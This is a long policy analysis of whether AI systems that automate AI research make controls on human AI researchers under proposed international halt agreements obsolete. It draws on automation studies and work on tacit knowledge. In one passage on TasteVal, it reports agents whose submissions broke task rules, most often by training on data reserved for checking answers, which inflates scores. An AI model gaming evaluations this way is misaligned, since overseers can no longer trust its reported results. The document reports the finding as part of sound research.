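# Does automated AI research make controls on human AI researchers obsolete?

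## What are controls on AI researchers meant to achieve?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Some researchers and policy groups think further progress is dangerous enough that governments should halt it or confine it to one supervised project. Their proposals usually begin with controls on the specialised chips that AI development requires. Some proposals would also restrict and monitor the people who know how to improve the models. Controls on people rest on the assumption that only a fairly small number of people can do this research. AI systems that can do the research themselves put that assumption in doubt.

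### The inputs to AI progress

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, data and algorithms as three inputs to frontier progress. Compute is computing power. Engineers measure it either as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed or as the capacity of the chips available, often in "H100-equivalents" (one equals a single Nvidia H100 processor). Data is the text, images and artificially generated material a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, such as the network's design and training procedure. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which yield a more capable model with the same compute or an equally capable one with less.

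Developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, and inference is running the finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights are stored as a file, which is about one terabyte for the top open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

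A group also needs the know-how to turn chips and data into a frontier model. People can carry this know-how in their heads or record it in documents and code. A trained model may also contain it.

An exclusive development regime bans frontier AI development by everyone, or by everyone except one sanctioned project. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI drafted a full agreement for one, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting the halt include a single, globally monitored development project. The draft works mainly through hardware because,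 according to MIRI's *Summary* of the text, software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks in design and manufacture.

### Why a limit on compute decays

The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. These limits hold capability down only as long as training methods don't improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, a hundredth as much, in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). A capability that now requires the largest permitted training run could then be reached without being monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the same rate in chips: a model that needed 10,000 H100s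 in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

The threefold figure is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The hundredfold fall takes 6.6 years at a twofold annual rate, 2.6 years at sixfold, and a little over 13 months at sixtyfold.

The historical average may also overstate what would happen under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Developers moved from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and they divided compute better between model size and data. The benefit of both changes depends on the scale of training. This evidence is partly extrapolation, but if it is right, developers confined to small runs would benefit less. A compute limit would then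 last longer than 4.2 years, though it would still weaken over time.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold, which is around two years of ordinary progress in one step. They also worry about approaches outside deep learning, the family of methods behind today's frontier models, because a rival approach might need far less compute from the start. A government could not deal with such surprises by lowering its compute limit on a schedule.

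To make a compute limit last, a regime has to slow the research that weakens it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

Article VIII of the draft defines restricted research, and it reaches well beyond training methods. It covers:

- methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train;
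- methods for spreading training across many sites, or for evading the compute limits in some other way;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chips are on the list because they are improving too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year. A data centre with more efficient chips also draws less power and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

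A technical body with representatives from the member states would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could proceed under monitoring, or prohibited, which could not. States could not assist prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The body could redraw these boundaries as the field changes, and would have to, because the draft doesn't fully specify them.

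Under Article IX, each state sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work comes close to restricted research, tells them what is restricted and penalises violations. The agency also gives them a secure place to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. To let states check on one another, the draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in adjacent areas. The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The draft also suggests monitoring the same people's employment status and placing auditors from the two countries inside high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations. An earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also provided for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", a word that the November 2025 text drops.

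Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for employment monitoring. They use it partly to show that governments can pay experts to avoid dangerous work as well as punish them for doing it.

Controls on AI researchers are meant to deter banned research and to detect it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects a ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on credible enforcement. Detection relies on experts being scarce. A government that wanted a secret programme would have to recruit from a small pool, and Barnett thinks it might struggle to do so without other states noticing.

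### How many people this concerns

The size of the pool depends on where one draws the line, and the estimates from Scher and colleagues span five orders of magnitude.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors credited on six models, raised to allow for other companies |
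| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies |
| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI platforms and students on online courses |

For the top row they also quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated in a 2025 interview that there were "sub-150" people to whom he would give the costly compute that a frontier model needs. This is one executive's view of whom he would back with a very large budget, so it leaves out people who could make progress with a smaller one, or more slowly. The 5,000 figure is too high, because contributor lists credit many people whom a project could replace.

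An intelligence service could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people, but it could not interview tens of millions. Scher settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure, which would mean a large but not absurd number of interviews. The case for watching researchers therefore depends on the relevant people being those in the upper rows of the table.

### Controls already in use

Governments and companies already restrict AI staff, though for a different purpose. In China, some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in 2026. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). A separate regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, allows exit bans on citizens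 who break technology import and export rules, The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. The law firm Han Kun (2026) interprets that regulation narrowly, saying that it requires an actual violation and that officials may not keep someone in the country solely because of their occupation or employer. In the United States, the "deemed export" rule requires an organisation to get a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign person, because the law treats the sharing as an export. Scher and colleagues suggest that a research ban could build on this rule. Companies can use non-compete clauses, which keep departing employees from joining a rival for a set period.

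All of these controls protect somebody's lead. The Chinese travel limits succeed if the engineer stays in Hangzhou and keeps improving models there, which is what Article IX exists to prevent. Both are based on the belief that people take their know-how with them when they move.

### The argument that such controls become obsolete

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. An AI-R&D-capable model is one that can do most of the work of advancing frontier AI with little or no expert direction. Barnett writes that restrictions focused on human researchers "would be far less effective" if AI systems can automate the research. Scher makes the stronger claim that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until models become good enough, after which "only compute is needed".

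1. Controls on researchers work because frontier progress needs know-how that few people have.
2. AI-R&D-capable models will supply that know-how.
3. Anyone who holds the weights of such a model can copy them and run the copies wherever there are enough chips.
4. So an outsider with the weights and the chips needs no expert researchers.
5. So a regime should move its effort from researchers to models and chips.

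Premise 2 is a forecast, and the argument depends heavily on the word "most" in the definition above. Suppose a model does 95 percent of the work, but only Luan's 150 people can do the remaining 5 percent. Then premise 2 is nearly true but step 4 is false, because the outsider still has to find one of the 150.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute once an outsider has the model file, but the outsider must first get it. The phrase "only compute is needed" omits this requirement. Scher writes elsewhere in the same paper that, under most plausible regimes, automating restricted research would take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The phrase is accurate if a developer has already published those weights. "Enough chips" must also include the chips needed to test research ideas, as well as those needed to run the model that generates them.

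Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. It also assumes that a regime can control models and chips at least as well as it can control people, and that watching people serves no other purpose. Scher sees considerations on both sides of the first assumption. AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, but intensive monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people.

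Someone who accepts all five steps could still mean either of two things by "obsolete". The stronger claim is that the controls become useless, so that a determined outsider would get just as far, just as fast, whether or not anyone was watching the experts. This requires the strongest reading of premises 2 and 3, in which models fully replace the best researchers and the outsider can obtain the weights and chips. The weaker claim is that the controls become secondary. They would still slow some projects and expose others, but would achieve less than the same effort spent on hardware. Barnett's phrase "far less effective" commits him only to the weaker claim, which could hold even if models did nearly all the work, provided that a good researcher still made a project faster.

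The controls might instead have to target people who can copy a model's weights or who run a large cluster of chips, whether or not they could invent a training method. A regime might watch these people as closely as it had watched researchers, but a register of the few hundred best researchers would no longer cover the right people.

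## How much AI research can AI systems do without human experts?

By late 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other tools) could write and debug most of the code that AI research needs. They could also run small experiments about as well as good researchers, once a person set the problem and supplied a way to score the answer. People still set research priorities and decided which results to trust.

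The effect of AI research automation on controls on researchers depends on whether models speed experts up or replace them. If a model makes experts three times as fast, a secret project needs fewer of them but still has to recruit some. It could skip recruitment if a model could do the work without them. Company figures mostly describe experts working with a model, so they measure a speed-up. Evidence of replacement has to come from tests without an expert, and even these usually contain some hidden expert work, because somebody picked the problem, prepared the data and wrote the scoring program.

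AI research is a cycle in which researchers choose a problem, design an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result. If an idea works on a small model, they scale it up to a large one. AI agents can do some of these steps much better than others.

### Writing and running the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) is the most detailed account of automation inside a frontier company. In May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality.

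Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that a model called Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark expect that the true figure was somewhat lower. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, a literal fourfold gain would mean that AI was as valuable to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

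In all these figures, AI sped up the work of an engineer who still set the goals and reviewed the results. Anthropic's training-code test comes closer to showing that AI can replace an expert. Anthropic gives each new Claude release a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Nobody helps the model during the test, so it replaces an expert on this task. But the task is narrow, and the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Favaro and Clark warn against reading it as a speedup of real training.

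Agents have also improved at less well-defined work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended coding requests from Anthropic's staff, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days. A novice might have been able to make the same request, but this is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish.

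A group without experts would spend much of its time repeating published work, and agents are good at this too. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. According to Favaro and Clark, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

### Designing and interpreting experiments

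Experiments use compute, so a researcher who needs fewer of them gets more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used this to measure the judgement that goes into experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and protecting them against hostile prompts. The model under test acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. The researcher model read the report on each one before designing the next, until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

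Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, did the same job under the same limits, with the same model coding for them. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the expert's chip time divided by the chip time the model needs for an equally good result, so a model that needs 10 hours to match an expert's 20-hour result scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03.

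This is strong evidence of replacement, because the model beat the best available expert and no person helped it during a run. But people had already spent about 30 hours designing and building each task, and each included a fast, reliable scoring program, which frontier research rarely has. To test how much the scoring program mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it and the data for checking answers on four of the tasks, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. The score of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had the scoring program. Taken at face value, though, the scores mean that Opus 5.0 went from matching the best expert to needing nearly twice the expert's chip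 time.

Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied by chance when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In a project with no experts, there might be nobody to notice when the model mistook noise for progress.

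The trend in these scores depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the chip-time score of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that. Recent models reach an expert's answer much sooner than older ones did, but the quality of the final result, regardless of chip time, has doubled relative to the experts' only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are also improving gradually at the related skill of predicting how an experiment will turn out. They have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best prediction that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would close 90 percent of it by October 2030.

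Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a component that was absent from the published literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent a method. If so, the test can't show whether models can invent, or whether experts are more inventive than models.

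### Choosing what to work on

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let models choose their own research problems, whereas TasteVal supplied the problem. Six models each read seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026 and proposed five small experiments per paper, working either as a single agent or as a team. Before any experiment ran, each agent predicted the outcomes and ranked its five proposals. A separate model then ran every proposed experiment on one GPU, within 45 minutes, and three models audited the results.

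Of the 415 proposals, the auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that reviewers thought few researchers would have listed. This is respectable output for agents given only a paper and its code, though most proposals stayed close to the paper and only 5 percent opened a new direction. The agents were worse at identifying their best ideas. An agent's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that it did so more often than the first experiment the agent had written down. The auditors and reviewers were also models, so the count of 194 depends on the same kind of judgement that the study set out to test.

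In a study by Si and colleagues that Kanke describes, expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ideas, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. This is a reason to distrust judgements of ideas that nobody has tried.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of choice, the next step within an investigation. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 had the better idea 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview, five months later, 64 percent. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models had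 the better idea only about 20 percent of the time.

If both rates held generally, a model would win more than half of such choices only if researchers went astray at more than about 68 percent of them (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Anthropic does not say how often its researchers go astray. The test therefore shows that models can speed up research by catching many of an expert's mistakes. It is weak evidence that they could lead the investigation, particularly because an expert had brought every session to the point where the model took over.

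Judging whole proposals is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how often models agree with experts about which of two AI safety research proposals is better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers held strong views. A human expert would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The experts may be wrong about which proposal would have worked.

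Models may be able to learn this sort of judgement from records. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that eleven frontier models barely beat chance at rating pitches for management research. Language models further trained on journals' publication decisions could make distinctions that both the frontier models and human experts had missed. This result comes from another field, and a journal's decision to publish is a poor substitute for knowing whether an AI training method works. But AI companies hold large records of which experiments worked.

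Developers still leave the research agenda to people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the agents in use at four frontier companies and, according to Kanke, found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026 that agents propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

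### Whole projects without supervision

In a few tests, agents have run a project from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of this gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute.

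The agents replaced human experts within one project, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents had solved the small version of the problem but not the large one. A frontier developer has to overcome this difficulty because most of its ideas start on small models.

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version of TasteVal in which a single agent designed the experiments and wrote the code. Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 with a separate coder, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone cost about half as much. In one of the 48 solo runs, the agent's scored submission broke the task's rules. In the main experiment, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking answers, which inflates the score. None of the current frontier models' final submissions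 broke the rules in that way, but the tasks and prompts had been carefully designed to discourage it. A project without experts would have to write those safeguards itself or trust a model to write them.

Systems that carry research through to a finished paper have existed since 2024, when the company Sakana AI presented its AI Scientist. Kanke's review of work on such agents lists frequent failures to complete experiments, written results that don't match the underlying code, and poor judgement about when there is enough evidence. An expert can catch these faults by reading the code, but someone who can't read it has to rely on the paper, which may look convincing.

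There is least evidence on whether AI systems can scale up training runs without human experts. TasteVal's tasks ran on one H100 and Kanke's experiments on one GPU, while a frontier training run may need tens of thousands of chips. Agents help keep such runs going, as with the crashing jobs, but experienced staff work alongside them. Favaro and Clark give no specific year for the stage at which agents build and train models themselves, marking it "20XX?".

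The most direct test for an exclusive development regime would give a team of experts and a team of novices the same chips and models, and compare how far each got. None of these studies did this. In each one, experts either stayed involved or set up the task and then left.

### How much faster a company moves with its experts in place

METR has also tried to measure the overall effect on one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the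 rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. By simple arithmetic, Anthropic would then have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI (1 plus a fifth of 0.9). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

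Anthropic's own estimate is similar. In a public document from August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

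Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, its researchers feel about four times as productive, and its models improve about twice as fast. The periods and baselines differ, but the gain is smaller for measures closer to actual model improvement. These figures also come from a company whose experts are all still working, so they don't show what would happen without them.

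### Amdahl's law and the part left to people

Each of these results relied on something people had supplied. A group without experts would have to get it from a model or do without it.

| Evidence | What people supplied | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Goals and review | Speed-up |
| Anthropic's training-code test | Starting code, goal and checks | Replacement on a narrow task |
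| TasteVal | Problem, data and scoring program | Replacement on small experiments |
| rTaste | A recent paper and its code | Partial replacement, with weak ranking of ideas |
| Anthropic's next-step test | The session up to that point | Speed-up |
| Anthropic's agents on weak supervision | Problem and scoring rubric | Replacement, without clean transfer to large models |
| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | The entire research staff | Speed-up |

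Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of the work gets faster. If a fraction *h* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*). For example, if humans still do a tenth of AI research at the old speed, making the other nine tenths ten times as fast speeds up research as a whole about 5.3 times. Making them a hundred times as fast speeds it up about 9.2 times, and the overall speedup can't exceed ten times however fast they become. The remaining human work has already held Anthropic back. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the bottleneck, and staff had more ideas and new tools than they could pursue.

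Under Amdahl's law, a company gets a tenfold speedup when AI does nine tenths of the work almost instantly and human experts do the rest. A group without experts would get stuck after the first nine tenths, unless the model could do the remaining tenth passably.

A group without experts can still make progress if its model has only passable judgement, but it will need more chips and time. Suppose an expert's chosen research direction succeeds one time in three, and a model's one time in nine. The group using the model then has to try three times as many directions. Whether it could do so depends on how far compute limits automated research. TasteVal gives a rough idea of the extra chip time needed for small experiments. Without a scoring program, Opus 5.0 needed about 1.9 times as much chip time as the expert, which a patient group could tolerate. GPT-4 needed more than thirty times as much,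 even with a scoring program.

This trade only works if the group can recognise success. A team that tries nine directions and can't tell a real improvement from a lucky run won't know which to build on. More experiments can make up for bad choices of direction but not for misread results, so the weakness that Jaffe and Sherburn observed in reading noisy results may matter more to a group without experts than a weakness in choosing directions. A reliable measure of progress would remove much of the difficulty, and some parts of AI development have one, such as how well a model predicts unseen text.

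### The dispute over research judgement

Some sceptics doubt the evidence itself, much of which comes from Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR's assessment appeared, with its key evidence removed, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic. METR says it took no payment, though it did accept free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, has accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he expects progress to continue but doesn't consider Anthropic's evidence a game changer.

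The commercial motive is a good reason to discount the staff poll and the code counts. It is a weaker reason to discount TasteVal, which comes from a separate organisation, P-Zero Research, and tests several companies' models against experts on tasks the models had not seen.

A more substantial objection is that people still do the most important work, which is choosing problems and judging results. If that work determines how fast AI advances, experts stay necessary however much of the other work agents take over. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop, held well before most of these measurements existed, disagreed about how far automation could go.

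Favaro and Clark reply that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at that cycle. On this view, a group without experts could make a lot of progress with persistence and compute.

The history of algorithmic progress fits this reply badly. The study that traced most of the measured efficiency gains to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data suggests that progress came mostly from a few big steps. If future gains also come in big steps, a group that can make only small ones will fall behind anyone who can find the next big one. But those two changes are now public, so a group starting today can use them without having to discover them. The study also measured only how much compute a given result requires,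 so it leaves out the many small fixes that a large training run needs to succeed.

The two sides also disagree about whether research will keep needing human judgement. Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in the next-step test supports them, as does the three-month doubling in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute their TasteVal trend mainly to models getting better at tuning and adapting known methods, and say it may slow if further gains require new ideas. They did not measure how well models choose problems. Models have improved fastest where an experiment returns a clear score within hours, but it may take years to learn whether a research agenda was right.

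A secret project under a halt might not need its own research agenda. It would probably first try to rebuild what the leading companies had already built, so it could take many of its problems from published papers and its targets from the known abilities of existing models. Agents that can reproduce papers, run experiments to reach a fixed score and find faults in code are well suited to this work. Going beyond what anyone had built before the halt would require more of the judgement that agents have yet to demonstrate. Agents are therefore likely to replace experts in rebuilding existing systems before they can do so in advancing the frontier.

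## Does frontier know-how reside in people, documents or models?

A group that wants to rebuild a frontier model without the people who built it has to get their know-how from somewhere else. Published papers and open-weight models contain a good deal of it, and companies' private code and records contain more. The rest exists only in the staff's judgement and habits. Controls on researchers matter most if that part is large and nothing else can replace it.

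### Knowledge that people can't write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know things they cannot tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't say how. Polanyi argued that someone using a skill attends to the whole and only relies on the details. People can describe what they attend to, but are often unsure or unaware of the details.

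Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* includes a later definition by the social scientists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody could. That uncertainty matters because a machine with good records might recover know-how that people could have written down but never did.

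The best-known study of tacit knowledge concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built one could make the simplest version in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The British laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by taking on somebody who had worked in one.

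Part of the trouble was rivalry. Scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and one of the Canadians admitted that a published article never contained enough for anyone else to do the work. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One Canadian scientist could tell only from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. But a second British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the group that got stuck lost perhaps six months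 and £2,000.

Such delays can be much longer. Western scientists did not manage to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor until 1999, about twenty years after it was made. The quality factor describes how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses energy. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

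MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, people would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb, and making it again would be partly reinvention. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945, yet copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a ruined country, and that a group willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

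AI development differs from these cases because most of the apparatus is software. A laboratory that copied a laser could get the electrical transformer wrong without knowing that it mattered, whereas someone who copies a training program gets every setting exactly, including any whose importance nobody has noticed. But having the copy doesn't mean knowing what to change when the data, the chips or the size of the model changes.

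### The tacit part of AI development

Experienced developers have some sense of which small-scale results will hold at large scale. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Other ideas fail in small experiments but work at large scale. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, one of whom suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A novice who tested the method only on a small model might discard it. The researcher thought developers could reduce the problem by finding the smallest scale at which a test is still informative, which also takes some experience to judge.

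Large training runs also fail in ways that few people have had the chance to learn about. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. One said that much of his work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical paper wouldn't mention. Another had to reverse-engineer the design of AI chips to write faster code for them. Those who worked on large experiments described running them as a significant challenge, while those who ran small ones barely mentioned it as a separate task. Owen was unsure whether the lack of training data on this work would be a serious obstacle to automating it. Claude's success with the crashing jobs at Anthropic suggests that a model can do at least some of this work, given access to the cluster.

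Know-how also includes knowing which experiments have already failed, and a newcomer who could skip them would save a good deal of money. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of compute for the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial experiments. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware served other purposes too, so the difference between the two figures is not what DeepSeek spent on failed experiments.

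Knowledge that an idea failed is often secret but easy to put into words. A researcher can say "we tried that and it didn't work" in a few seconds, though it is harder to say whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug. Many successful methods are also secret but easy to describe. Participants in a RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. By contrast, a complete training pipeline may contain tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

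Frontier know-how therefore includes secrets that someone can reveal in a single conversation and skills that a lab can acquire only by hiring people who have them or through long practice. How fast secrets spread is weak evidence of how fast skills spread.

### What the market for researchers shows

Companies behave as though the know-how is in people. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The competition continued in August 2026, when Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described researchers moving constantly between laboratories. Axios also noted that this movement harms the laboratories, because research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams used to working together. If so, some know-how belongs to a team, and a company that hires one member gets only part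 of it.

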